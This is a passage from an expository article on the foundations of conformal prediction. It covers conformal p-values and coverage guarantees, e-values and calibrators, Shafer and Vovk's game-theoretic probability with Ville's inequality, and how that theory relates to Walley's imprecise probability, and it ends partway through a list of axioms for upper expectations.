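# Game-theoretic probability and e-values as foundations of conformal prediction

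## What do conformal prediction, p-values and e-values guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the single answer of any learning algorithm with a set of answers, and bounds the chance that the set omits the right one. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits might return {3, 8} for a smudged image, using a rule that leaves out the true digit at most 10% of the time. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Glenn Shafer and others developed the method from the 1990s onwards. It is appealing because it assumes only that the order of the data carries no information, and its guarantee holds even if the algorithm is a poor one.

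Over the same years Shafer and Vovk built a theory of probability out of betting games, which they call game-theoretic probability. In such a game one player announces prices for bets, a second player buys some of them, and the prices lose credibility as the second player's money grows. The theory is connected to conformal prediction through testing. Conformal prediction decides whether a label belongs in the prediction set by testing the hypothesis that this label is the true one. The test can use p-values, which are standard in statistics, or e-values, which are the payoffs of bets.

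### Exchangeable data

Most theory in machine learning assumes that the observations are IID, meaning that each is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Conformal prediction requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines this formally as the joint distribution of the sequence staying the same under every permutation. IID data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be IID. For example, every order of cards dealt from a shuffled pack is equally likely, but the first card changes the odds for the second. The two assumptions are essentially equivalent for infinite sequences but not for finite ones, as *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) explains.

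Both assumptions are strong because they rule out changes over time in how the data are generated. If a hospital replaces its scanner halfway through the year, the images from before and after are not interchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds. Vovk cites Shafer's reminder that Leibniz raised this objection with Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that probabilities change when causes change.

### From scores to prediction sets

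Conformal prediction starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual an observation is compared with the others. For predicting a quantity, the score can be the distance between the actual value and the algorithm's prediction. For handwritten digits, Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, divides an image's distance to the nearest image with the same label by its distance to the nearest image with a different label, so an image labelled "7" scores high if it is much closer to a 1 than to any other 7. The only requirement is symmetry, which means that reordering the data must reorder the scores in the same way without changing their values. Exchangeable data then yield exchangeable scores. A badly chosen score makes the prediction sets large and uninformative, but the guarantee still holds.

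Suppose there are n past observations with known labels, the calibration set, and a new object whose label nobody knows yet. In the commonest version, split conformal prediction, the user trains the algorithm on separate data first, so that calibration starts with the score function already settled. The user then tries out a candidate label and computes the score that the new object would have with it. The conformal p-value of the candidate is

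p = (number of the n + 1 scores at least as large as the candidate's, its own included) / (n + 1).

The prediction set at level α keeps every label whose p-value is above α. The true label's score is exchangeable with the n others, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among them, and the chance that its p-value is α or less is at most α. The set's coverage, meaning the probability that it contains the true label, is therefore at least 1 − α. When no two scores tie, coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025, *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*), so with a few hundred calibration points the sets miss the true label at a rate close to α.

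Suppose the nine calibration scores are 1, 2, ..., 9 and a candidate label scores 12. Of the ten scores, only the candidate's own is at least 12, so its p-value is 1/10. At level 0.1 the prediction set excludes the label, because it keeps only labels with p-values above 0.1. At level 0.05 the set contains every label, because no p-value computed from ten scores can be smaller than 1/10. That prediction is correct but useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle this case in their algorithm by making the score threshold infinite when there are too few calibration scores. Excluding any label at level 0.05 requires at least 19. A candidate scoring 12,000 would also have a p-value of 1/10, since p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores.

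The plain p-value moves in steps of 1/10 here, so it is conservative at levels between the steps. A smoothed version breaks ties at random. It counts the scores larger than the candidate's, adds θ times the number of scores equal to the candidate's (its own included), and divides the total by 10, where θ is a random number uniform between 0 and 1. The candidate scoring 12 now gets p = θ/10, so level 0.05 excludes it half the time. A true label has the top score one time in ten and is excluded in half of those cases, so the error rate is exactly 0.05. Vovk also gives a stronger property. When IID observations arrive one by one, the successive smoothed p-values are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. One can bet against this claim because it is definite and anyone can compute the p-values.

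### Coverage is an average

The coverage theorem's guarantee is an average over both the draw of the calibration data and the draw of the new case. But a user typically calibrates once, makes predictions for months, and wants to know what coverage that one calibration will give. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues measured this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), using microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, calibrated it many times on separate small calibration sets with a 90% target, and checked each calibration on held-out images. The average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. With ten calibration points, however, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, and the shortfall disappeared only at 200 points.

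The 19% follows from how the threshold is set. With ten points and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. For IID data, coverage falls below 85% exactly when all ten scores lie below the 85th percentile of the score distribution, which has probability 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.197.

More calibration data fixes this. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) states a bound, proved by Vovk in 2012, that shows how much is needed. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of n calibration points, split conformal prediction has coverage of at least 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 0.1, the square-root term is 0.34 at n = 10, which is far too large to be useful, and it falls to 0.05 only at n = 461. Kladny and colleagues use a binomial form of the guarantee and also find it informative only for large calibration sets. They criticize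 how people use the theorem and don't show that the theorem is wrong.

The average over new cases is harder to remove. Suppose that the sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time for four fifths of patients, and 70% of the time for the rest. Overall coverage is then 90%, which is all that the theorem guarantees. A user can calibrate separately within a few large groups chosen in advance, but cannot extend this to each individual. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), no method achieves coverage at every single value of the features without degenerate prediction sets. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) likewise reports that exact coverage of this kind is generally impossible in finite samples without assumptions about the distribution. A 90% set for one patient therefore comes from a procedure with a 90% success rate across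 patients, which does not mean that this patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis.

### P-variables and e-variables

A hypothesis in statistics is a set of probability distributions, and the null hypothesis is the one on trial. Exchangeability is a null hypothesis in this sense, made up of all the distributions that are indifferent to order. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define two measures of evidence against a null hypothesis. Both are functions of the data, and each condition must hold under every distribution in the null:

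- A p-variable P satisfies Pr(P ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1.
- An e-variable E is never negative and satisfies 𝔼[E] ≤ 1, where 𝔼 stands for the expected value.

A p-value and an e-value are the values that a p-variable and an e-variable take on the actual data. Small p-values and large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. The conformal p-value is a p-value in this sense, and its null hypothesis is that the calibration data and the new object, with its candidate label, are exchangeable.

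The condition on E describes a bet. If the null is true, someone who pays 1 for a ticket worth E can expect to get back at most 1, so a person who believes the null should be willing to sell the ticket at that price. Ramdas and Wang consider eight tosses of a coin that all come up heads except the third. The null is that the coin is fair. At each toss, a bettor puts three quarters of their money on heads and one quarter on tails at even odds, so each head multiplies the money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5. A starting stake of 1 grows to 1.5⁷ × 0.5, about 8.5, which is an e-value. The p-value for the same tosses is 0.035 if the experimenter planned to toss eight times and 0.078 if the plan was to stop at the first run of five heads, but the e-value is about 8.5 under either plan.

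Markov's inequality turns an e-value into a test. Since E is at least c when E ≥ c and at least 0 otherwise,

c · Pr(E ≥ c) ≤ 𝔼[E] ≤ 1, and so Pr(E ≥ c) ≤ 1/c.

If the null is true, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 0.05, so rejecting the null when the e-value is at least 20 gives a test at level 0.05. Ville's inequality extends this bound to a bettor's money over a whole sequence of bets. Gauthier and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to prediction sets. A set that excludes only labels with an e-value of 20 or more against them has coverage of at least 95%.

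The bound is usually loose. It is exact only for a ticket that pays either 20 or nothing, with the expected value at its limit of 1. Ramdas and Wang work out a two-sided test of whether a normal distribution has mean zero, in which the p-value reaches 0.01 when the estimate lies 2.58 standard errors from zero, while one simple e-value reaches 100 only at 3.27. In principle an e-value can match any test, because a test at level 0.05 amounts to a ticket that pays 20 if the test rejects. But in practice people choose e-variables for other properties, above all that, unlike p-values, they can be combined by simply averaging or multiplying them. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however the underlying variables depend on one another. The product of independent e-values, which corresponds to reinvesting the winnings of each bet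 in the next, is also an e-value.

### Turning p-values into e-values

A calibrator is a decreasing function f that turns every p-variable P into an e-variable f(P). Vovk and Wang show that a nonnegative decreasing function is a calibrator if and only if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. An exact p-variable is uniform on that interval under the null, so the area equals the expected value of f(P). A conservative p-variable tends to take larger values, and because f is decreasing, the expected value of f(P) is then no larger than the area.

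The functions κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, all have area exactly 1. Setting κ = 0.5 gives

e = 0.5/√p.

The calibrator 0.5/√p turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5, and 0.0025 into 10. To reach 20, the threshold for a test at level 0.05, the p-value must be as small as 0.000625. Conformal p-values can only be that small when there are many calibration scores. With nine calibration scores, the e-value is at most 0.5/√0.1, about 1.6. A single observation can reach 20 only with at least 1,599 calibration scores, whereas 19 are enough to exclude a label at level 0.05 using the p-value directly. Other calibrators give larger e-values for small p-values. The function 1/√p − 1 gives 9 at p = 0.01, but it gives 0 at p = 1, which leaves a bettor who reinvests everything with no capital for later bets.

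The function e = 1/p is not a calibrator. The area under 1/p between 0 and 1 is infinite, so a ticket paying 1/p would have infinite expected value under the null, and a price of 1 would be too low. With nine calibration scores, the plain conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/10, but the expected value of 1/p is still above 1. If the scores have no ties, it is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9.

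Ramdas and Wang use bets to explain why 1/p is not an e-value. If a threshold r is fixed in advance, a ticket that pays 1/r when the p-value is at most r, and nothing otherwise, is fair. A bettor who had chosen r = 0.01 and then saw p = 0.01 would hold 100. Claiming 1/p whatever p turns out to be amounts to choosing r after seeing the result. No calibrator can exceed 1/p at any point, because for a decreasing f the product p·f(p) is at most the area under f up to p, which is at most 1. Picking the most favourable κ after seeing p is a smaller version of the same mistake. At p = 0.01 it gives about 8, while a bettor who had committed to κ = 0.5 holds 5. Vovk and Wang therefore treat the larger figure as an overoptimistic upper bound, not an e-value.

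## How does a betting game produce upper and lower probabilities?

The bettor on eight coin tosses knew the fair price of every ticket because the null hypothesis supplied a probability for heads. In *Probability and Finance*, Shafer and Vovk (2001) instead start with whatever prices someone is willing to announce and use them to work out the cost of betting on an event. Each event gets an ordinary probability if the prices cover every bet, but may get only a range if they cover fewer. The ends of that range are the event's upper and lower probabilities.

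### The three players

The players are Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1, and every round n has three moves:

1. Forecaster announces prices for bets on the next outcome.
2. Skeptic takes any combination of these bets, in any amounts, or none.
3. Reality announces the outcome.

Skeptic's capital then changes from Kₙ₋₁ to Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ − (price of his bets) + (their payoff). All three players see every move as it happens. Skeptic must never make a bet that could leave him with negative capital.

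When Forecaster announces a complete probability distribution for the outcome, the second move can be described more simply. Skeptic chooses a payoff that is never negative and whose expected value under the distribution equals his current capital. He pays all his capital for it, and the payoff becomes his new capital. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) uses this description throughout.

The rules don't specify how Reality chooses. She may flip a coin, obey a physical law, or look at Skeptic's bets and try to make him lose. Forecaster needs no overall plan either. Shafer and Vovk's example is a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each evening, drawing on maps, experience and a computer program always under development. No probability distribution for the whole year's weather ever exists for a statistician to test. But Skeptic can bet each evening at that evening's odds,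 and his capital at the end of the year records how the forecasts did.

### Upper and lower prices

Forecaster prices only one round at a time, but Skeptic can combine bets over several rounds to imitate a payoff that depends on all of them. Call a complete sequence of outcomes a path, and let X be a payoff that depends on the path. Its upper price is the least starting capital that covers it:

upper price of X = inf {α : some strategy turns α into at least X on every path}.

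The definition uses "inf" because Skeptic can sometimes get as close as he likes to the least capital without reaching it. Later work such as *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) uses the same definition under the name "upper expectation".

The lower price of X is the largest amount that an owner of X can guarantee by also betting in the game. It equals minus the upper price of −X, since selling a payoff is the same as buying its negative.

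Shafer and Vovk illustrate upper and lower prices with a share that costs $8 today. Suppose it will cost either $10 or $5 tomorrow, and X pays $100 if it rises and nothing if it falls. With $60 of capital, Skeptic takes a position in 20 shares. If the share rises, he gains $40 and has $100. If it falls, he loses $60 and has nothing. His capital matches X in both cases, so X has an exact price of $60. Now suppose the share could also stay at $8. The same position still covers X, and the upper price remains $60. The lower price drops to zero, because if the share does not move, X pays nothing and neither does any bet on the share. X then has a range of prices from $0 to $60, even though the share itself has a single price.

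For an event E, let X pay 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. The upper price of this payoff is the upper probability of E, and its lower price is the lower probability. The two are linked by

lower probability of E = 1 − upper probability that E does not happen.

To see why, suppose that certain bets guarantee the owner of a ticket on E at least β in total. If E fails, the ticket is worthless, so the bets must have gained at least β. If E happens, the ticket pays 1, so the bets can have lost at most 1 − β. The same bets therefore turn a stake of 1 − β into at least 1 whenever E fails, with no risk of debt. Conversely, any bets that do this guarantee the ticket's owner at least β.

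These definitions are useful only if Forecaster's prices are coherent, meaning that Skeptic cannot use them to make a sure profit. If Forecaster sold a ticket on heads for 0.4 and a ticket on tails for 0.5, the prices would be incoherent. Skeptic could buy one of each for 0.9 and collect 1 whatever happened, and by buying enough pairs he could cover any bounded payoff starting with no capital. If prices are coherent, the lower price of a payoff never exceeds its upper price, and every event has a lower and an upper probability between 0 and 1.

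In a coherent game of fixed length, a strategy that ends out of debt on every path never goes into debt, because if Skeptic were ever in debt, Reality could prevent any later gain. Endless games need an explicit limit on borrowing, because a gambler with unlimited credit who doubles his stake on heads after every tail comes out ahead as soon as one head appears. *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) therefore allows Skeptic to borrow only a finite amount.

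### Two flips of a loosely priced coin

Suppose Forecaster gives only an interval, [0.4, 0.6], for the price of heads on each of two flips. Skeptic can pay 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 on heads, and he can sell one for 0.4. Selling a heads ticket for 0.4 is equivalent to buying a tails ticket for 0.6, since either way he loses 0.6 on heads and gains 0.4 on tails. So he can bet on either side at a price of 0.6.

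To have 1 after two heads, Skeptic needs a starting capital of 0.36:

- Before the first flip he spends the whole 0.36 on 0.6 of a heads ticket. Tails leaves him with nothing, and heads gives him 0.6.
- After a head, he spends the 0.6 on one full heads ticket. A second head gives him 1.

No other strategy can start with less than 0.36. Suppose Reality flips a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. A heads ticket then costs its expected payoff of 0.6, while a tails ticket costs 0.6 but has an expected payoff of 0.4, so no strategy can increase Skeptic's expected capital. Two heads have probability 0.36, so a strategy that always holds at least 1 after two heads, and is never in debt, has an expected final capital of at least 0.36. It must therefore have started with at least that much.

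The lower probability of two heads is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The owner of a ticket on two heads can sell 0.4 of a heads ticket on the first flip for 0.16. If the first flip is a head, he sells a full heads ticket on the second flip for 0.4. After two heads, he has paid out on both sales and received 1 from his own ticket, which leaves him with 0.16. He also ends with 0.16 on every other path.

The event of at least one head has upper probability 0.84. Skeptic starts with 0.84, keeps 0.60 in cash, and spends 0.24 on 0.4 of a heads ticket. If the first flip is a head, he has 1 and stops. If it is a tail, he has 0.60 left and spends it on one full heads ticket for the second flip. The lower probability of at least one head is 1 minus the upper probability of two tails, or 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

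| Event | Upper probability | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| At least one head | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| First flip is a head | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Exactly one head | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Ordinary probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Here the upper probabilities of two heads and of at least one tail are 0.36 and 0.84, which add up to 1.20. The lower probabilities are 0.16 and 0.64, which add up to 0.80. The sums differ from 1 because there is a spread between Forecaster's buying and selling prices, which Skeptic pays on both sides if he covers the two events separately.

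The same waste appears when events combine. Covering "head then head" costs 0.36 and so does covering "head then tail", for a total of 0.72. Together the two sequences make up the event that the first flip is a head, which costs only 0.60 to cover. A Skeptic who covered the two sequences separately would hold 1.2 after a first head, and would spend it on a heads ticket and a tails ticket for the second flip. Those tickets together pay exactly 1, so he could have kept 1 in cash instead.

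The interval [0.4, 0.6] allows the coin's bias to change between flips, as the last row of the table shows. In the game, the probability of exactly one head ranges from 0.40 to 0.60, whereas with one fixed bias and independent flips it would lie between 0.48 and 0.50. The game's range is wider because Forecaster prices each flip separately, so the bias of the second flip can depend on the result of the first. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020) treats trees of this kind in general, with a separate set of prices at every branching point. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability also starts from ranges of prices, and takes the viewpoint of the person who offers them.

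### Capital processes and Ville's inequality

Once Skeptic fixes a strategy, his capital depends only on Forecaster's and Reality's moves so far. A supermartingale is a capital process of this kind, in which Skeptic may also throw money away. *Continuity of the Shafer-Vovk-Ville Operator* (2018) equivalently defines a supermartingale as a process whose next change has an upper price of zero or less at every point of the game. In the coin game, a process that moves from S to a on heads and b on tails is a supermartingale if S is always at least 0.6a + 0.4b and at least 0.4a + 0.6b. Skeptic's capital when he bets on two heads meets this condition with equality on the first flip, where S = 0.36, a = 0.6 and b = 0.

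Ville's inequality concerns a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative. For any c above 1, the event that it ever reaches c has upper probability at most 1/c. The proof consists of a strategy:

1. Take the strategy that produces the supermartingale, and divide every bet by c. Skeptic now starts with 1/c, and his capital is always the original capital divided by c.
2. Let him follow this strategy until his capital first reaches 1, which happens exactly when the original process first reaches c. From then on he makes no more bets.
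3. On every path where the original process reaches c, Skeptic ends with at least 1. On every other path he is never in debt.

A starting capital of 1/c therefore covers the event, so the event's upper probability, which is the least capital that covers it, is at most 1/c. The argument also holds for infinite games, because Skeptic's capital stays at 1 or more after he stops betting. It uses no probability distribution and no assumption about Reality.

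The inequality for ordinary probabilities follows. If Forecaster's prices are expected values under some distribution, no strategy increases Skeptic's expected capital. So if a strategy covers an event from a stake of 1/c, the event has probability at most 1/c. For c = 20, the probability is at most 0.05 over the whole game, no matter how often anyone checks the capital.

A bettor who reaches 20, keeps betting and falls back to 2 now has a capital of 2, and Shafer warns against pretending to have stopped at 20. The bettor may still report that the capital reached 20, if that threshold was chosen beforehand, because this event has upper probability at most 0.05. But the highest capital so far is not an e-value, for the same reason that 1/p is not an e-value when p is a p-value.

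### What small upper probabilities say about the world

The argument so far concerns only prices, and it allows Skeptic to become enormously rich. To connect the game with the world, Shafer and Vovk add the hypothesis that no strategy can both be certain to avoid bankruptcy and have a reasonable chance of making Skeptic rich. This is their form of Cournot's principle, which says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, is not expected to happen. If an event has an upper probability of 0.001, Skeptic can buy a ticket on it for 0.001 and multiply his money by a thousand if it happens. Anyone who believes that the prices describe the world must expect this bet to lose, and has a reason to reject the prices if it wins.

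The hypothesis that Skeptic will not get rich is optional. A follower of Bruno de Finetti, for whom probabilities are one person's betting odds, can announce prices without making any claim about what will happen, but must still be coherent. Shafer distinguishes coherence, which restricts what Forecaster may do, from the hypothesis about Skeptic, which is about Reality.

Only extreme values acquire meaning in this way. The range from 0.16 to 0.36 for two heads gives no reason to expect or rule out two heads on one occasion. Middling values matter over long runs, because many of them together imply that certain averages are very unlikely. Suppose measurement errors lie between −1 and 1, and Forecaster offers only one kind of bet on each error. Skeptic can choose any multiple of the error as his gain, at a price of zero. This sets the mean error at zero and leaves the rest of the distribution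 open. Skeptic divides his capital of 1 into halves. In each of 100 rounds, he stakes 27% of the first half's current value on a positive error, so that an error e multiplies that half by 1 + 0.27e, and 27% of the second half's current value on a negative error. If the average error is above 0.272, the first half grows at least 42-fold, to more than 20. The same happens to the second half if the average is below −0.272.

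The average of 100 errors will lie within 0.272 of zero unless Skeptic multiplies his money by 20. Shafer gives the same margin, using a strategy based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. A complete distribution and a free choice of bets would reduce the margin to about 0.20, so the missing prices widen it by only about 0.07 in this case. *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability* (2007) contains the general result, in which Forecaster supplies only a mean and two limits for each outcome.

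### Are "very small" and "in advance" too vague?

Shafer and Vovk acknowledge that "reasonable chance" is undefined, and they conclude that their hypothesis is neither an axiom nor a theorem. A critic can also ask how small a probability must be to count as "very small". Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability below one in 10³⁰, so every run of 100 tosses produces an event of tiny probability, and the critic can ask why that event doesn't count as evidence.

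The betting version replaces a cut-off with a scale. Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. These figures are chosen by convention, like the 5% level. The scale handles repeated attempts better than a cut-off does. Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 slightly different chemicals at the 5% level and gets a significant result only on the last. Each test is a bet of 1 that returns 20 or nothing. She has bet 20 in total and got 20 back, so she has only multiplied her money by 1, which is no evidence of an effect.

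In the betting game, Skeptic must bet before the outcome is known. This gives a better answer to the worry about "in advance", because the condition that looked like an awkward proviso in Cournot's principle is now a rule of the game. If Skeptic had bet all his money on the exact sequence that came up, he would have multiplied it by more than 10³⁰, and everyone would rightly abandon the hypothesis of a fair coin. But in the critic's example, nobody had bet on the sequence.

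Some vagueness remains in practice because Skeptic is usually imaginary and his bets exist only in an analyst's report. Philip Dawid, who opened the discussion of Shafer's paper, described an experimenter who tosses a coin many times and reports only the initial stretch with the largest excess of heads. Bets on that stretch look impressive even though the coin is fair. The freedom to stop at any time assumes that the analyst reports all the data up to the stopping point. Someone must also be able to check that the strategy existed before the data did. A dated protocol or a program written beforehand can make this possible, but the inequality cannot replace either. Standard significance tests need the same safeguards and, as Shafer points out, also rest on Cournot's principle, so the objection gives no reason to prefer p-values.

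### From Ville to "Testing by betting"

Richard von Mises introduced into modern probability the idea that no gambling system should beat fair odds. In the 1920s he defined a probability as a limiting frequency that stays the same whichever trials a gambler selects. Jean Ville showed in his 1939 book that this condition was too weak. A sequence of tosses can satisfy it even if the proportion of heads never drops below one half, and a gambler who may vary his stakes can exploit that bias. Ville replaced von Mises's condition with a stronger one, that no strategy risking only a fixed sum can win without limit. This brought martingales, which track a gambler's capital in a fair game, into probability theory.

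Ville did not make betting the foundation of probability. According to Shafer, he considered averaging all computable betting strategies into a single universal one, found that no one could compute the average, and took this as a reason to prefer axioms. Andrei Kolmogorov had published such axioms in 1933, and they became standard. Joseph Doob later turned martingales into a technical tool of Kolmogorov's theory and removed the gambling from their definition. Shafer and Vovk restored it in their 2001 book, where they proved betting versions of the law of large numbers and other classical limit theorems. Their second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, appeared in 2019. The Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project, a website that Vovk maintains, lists over 50 working papers that followed the first book.

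In "Testing by betting", which he presented to the Royal Statistical Society in September 2020, Shafer proposed that scientists report the factor by which a bet against the null hypothesis multiplies the money risked. He calls this factor a betting score, and for a single bet it is an e-value. He argues that the public can understand it more easily than a p-value, and that people will not forget that a gambler may win by luck. Scores from successive experiments can also be combined by multiplication. If one team multiplies its money by 4 and another team then designs an unplanned follow-up that multiplies its money by 6, the combined score is 24.

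A bet also implies an alternative hypothesis. If P is the null distribution and S is a payoff with expected value 1 under P, then Q = S·P is a probability distribution, and S = Q/P is the likelihood ratio. In one of Shafer's examples, P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, Q is the same but with mean 1, and the observation is 30. The p-value is 0.00135, which looks like strong evidence against P, but the likelihood-ratio bet multiplies the money by only 1.34 because 30 is almost as surprising under Q.

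Christian Hennig, one of the discussants, objected that such examples depend on unrealistically precise alternatives. Shafer's own rule for converting p-values to betting scores, 1/√p − 1, supports this objection, since it turns the p-value of 0.00135 into a score of about 26. The same observation therefore scores 1.34 or 26, depending on which bet the scientist declared beforehand. Both scores are legitimate, but 1.34 measures only how a bet on a mean of 1 fared, and it would mislead a reader who took it as a general verdict on P. Dawid likewise noted that a scientist with no definite alternative in mind has too many bets to choose from. Shafer replied that one can average several bets, which is valid but leaves open which bets to include and how to weight them.

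Other discussants doubted that betting language would help. Hennig thought it gives scientists a stake in rejecting the null hypothesis, and that the metaphor is a poor choice because attitudes to gambling vary so much. Harry Crane wanted scientists to risk something real, since someone who bets play money loses nothing. Paul Vos held that a p-value is easy to explain as a proportion. Participants in the meeting's online chat asked for experiments on whether people misread betting scores less often than p-values. Shafer's paper cites studies in which teachers and scientists misinterpret p-values, but none that tests how they interpret betting scores, so his claim about communication remains a conjecture.

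Ryan Martin complained that procedures based on betting scores are less efficient than those based on p-values, since the scores fall short of 1/p. Shafer partly agrees, because he considers the all-or-nothing bet of a conventional test appropriate for a hypothesis that no one will test again. He argues for graduated bets because scientific hypotheses seldom have a final test, and a bettor who stakes everything on one result may have no capital left for the next.

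## How does this theory relate to Walley's imprecise probability?

Peter Walley set out his theory of imprecise probability in a 1991 book. He follows Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in treating a probability as a rate at which somebody is prepared to bet, and asks what a person who offers a range of prices is committed to. His theory mostly gives the same numbers as Shafer and Vovk's, but the numbers serve different purposes.

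### Prices as commitments

In Walley's theory, a gamble is a payoff that depends on an unknown outcome and may be negative. A subject's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price at which she commits to buy it, and her upper prevision is the lowest price at which she commits to sell it. She makes no commitment at prices between the two. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, these prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities. A subject who knows nothing can give every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, which is called the vacuous model. If a subject's two prices are always equal, she has ordinary probabilities in de Finetti's sense.

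Her commitments must be coherent. De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Probability Trees*, list four requirements. She rejects any gamble that can lose and cannot win, and accepts any that cannot lose. She also accepts the sum of any two gambles she accepts, and any nonnegative multiple of a gamble she accepts.

In one example, an urn holds red, green and blue balls, and the subject will pay up to 1/4 for a ticket on each colour. Coherence then fixes her selling prices too. Selling a ticket on red for 1/2 has the same result as buying tickets on green and blue for 1/4 each, so she must be willing to sell at that price, and her upper probability of red is 1/2.

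The same commitments correspond to a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each of them a nonnegative expected value. For the urn, these are the distributions that give each colour a probability of at least 1/4. The lower prevision of a gamble is its smallest expected value over the credal set. If a gamble pays 4 on red, 2 on green and nothing on blue, the worst distribution gives blue a probability of 1/2, and the lower prevision is 1.5.

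### A coherent subject in Forecaster's chair

Shafer and Vovk leave open how Forecaster chooses prices. De Cooman and Hermans have one of Walley's subjects choose them. They represent the game as a probability tree in which each node is a possible history of outcomes. Before the game starts, the subject declares for every node which gambles on the next outcome she would accept if the process reached it. Skeptic may hold her to any of these declarations. If he gives her a gamble h, she receives h and he receives −h.

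Now let f be a payoff that depends on the whole path through the tree. The subject should pay α for f if f − α is at least as good, on every path, as some total G of gambles that she has already agreed to accept. The condition can be written in two ways:

f − α ≥ G on every path, or equivalently f − G ≥ α on every path.

Skeptic's total gain from handing her those gambles is −G, so the right-hand inequality means that someone who owns f and also makes Skeptic's bets is sure to finish with at least α. The subject's lower prevision for f is the largest α that satisfies the left-hand inequality, and the game's lower price is the largest α that satisfies the right-hand one.

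De Cooman and Hermans prove that, for games of bounded length, every coherent subject has a matching game and every coherent game has a matching subject, with the same prices at every node where the game is still going on. The two senses of "coherent" also match, because a sure profit for Skeptic would be a sure loss for the subject.

The correspondence between the two theories holds only if the forecaster settles her prices for every node in advance. Her price at a node may be the price of a bet she makes now, which is called off unless the process reaches that node. It may also be the price she now considers right for a bet made after learning only that the process got there. Walley's updating principle equates the two. Neither is a promise about the price she will name once she is there, since by then she may have learned other things or changed her mind, and de Cooman and Hermans explicitly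 exclude that meaning. The correspondence therefore doesn't cover Shafer and Vovk's weather forecaster, who names each evening's price that evening.

### Working backwards through the tree

Prices at single nodes combine into prices for the whole process by backward recursion, which de Cooman and Hermans trace to Christiaan Huygens in the seventeenth century. Suppose a machine is either working or broken each day. If it works today, the probability that it works tomorrow lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and if it is broken, between 0.3 and 0.6. The machine works today, and a ticket pays 1 if it works on day 3. The ticket's lower price comes from starting at the end:

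1. On day 2, the lower price is 0.8 if the machine works and 0.3 if it is broken.
2. On day 1, treat those two prices as the payoff. The lower price is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 if the machine works, and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 if it is broken.
3. Today, the lower price is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65.

The same steps with the upper limits give an upper probability of about 0.86. After the first step the payoff is no longer 0 or 1, so the theory needs prices for gambles in general, not only probabilities of events.

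With credal sets, one instead chooses an extreme distribution at each node, computes an ordinary probability, and takes the smallest result over all the choices. The three-day tree has seven nodes with two extreme distributions each, so there are 128 combinations, and the smallest probability is again 0.65. De Cooman and Hermans point out that the work grows linearly with the number of steps for recursion and exponentially for enumeration.

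Recursion is exact only because the subject states her prices separately at each node. To see how it can fail otherwise, suppose that in the urn example an observer will report only whether the ball is blue. If it isn't, the subject's lower probability of green becomes 1/3. Working backwards, the ticket on green is worth 1/3 if the ball is not blue and nothing if it is. Her lower probability that the ball is not blue is 1/2, so the ticket's lower price is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but she had agreed to pay 1/4. The calculation goes too low because it combines a distribution that puts probability 1/2 on blue with another that puts 1/2 on red, and no single distribution in her credal set does both. In a tree with separate prices, the distribution at one node doesn't restrict the distribution at another, so every such combination is allowed.

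### Processes without a last day

De Cooman and Hermans warn that the match can break down when the game has no fixed end. Suppose that each day a lamp is certain to stay on, so a ticket that pays if it fails the next day costs nothing. The upper probability that the lamp fails by day n is then 0 for every n. In the game, the upper probability that it ever fails is also 0, because Skeptic can take a free ticket every day until it does. But coherence alone gives an upper probability of 1 that the lamp ever fails, because it combines bets only up to some finite day, and a lamp that is still on that day may fail later.

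A process of this kind, whose next state is always certain, is the example with which T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model*, explain why they looked for other axioms. They consider processes with finitely many states and no time limit. A payoff is "finitary" if it is bounded and depends on only a finite number of steps. They give a direct meaning only to the prices of finitary payoffs, because nobody could ever settle a bet that depends on the entire future. They ask five things of an upper expectation, their term for a rule that assigns an upper price to every payoff at every node:

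- For a payoff on the next outcome alone, it equals the price stated at that node.
- For a finitary payoff, it depends only on the paths that pass through the node.
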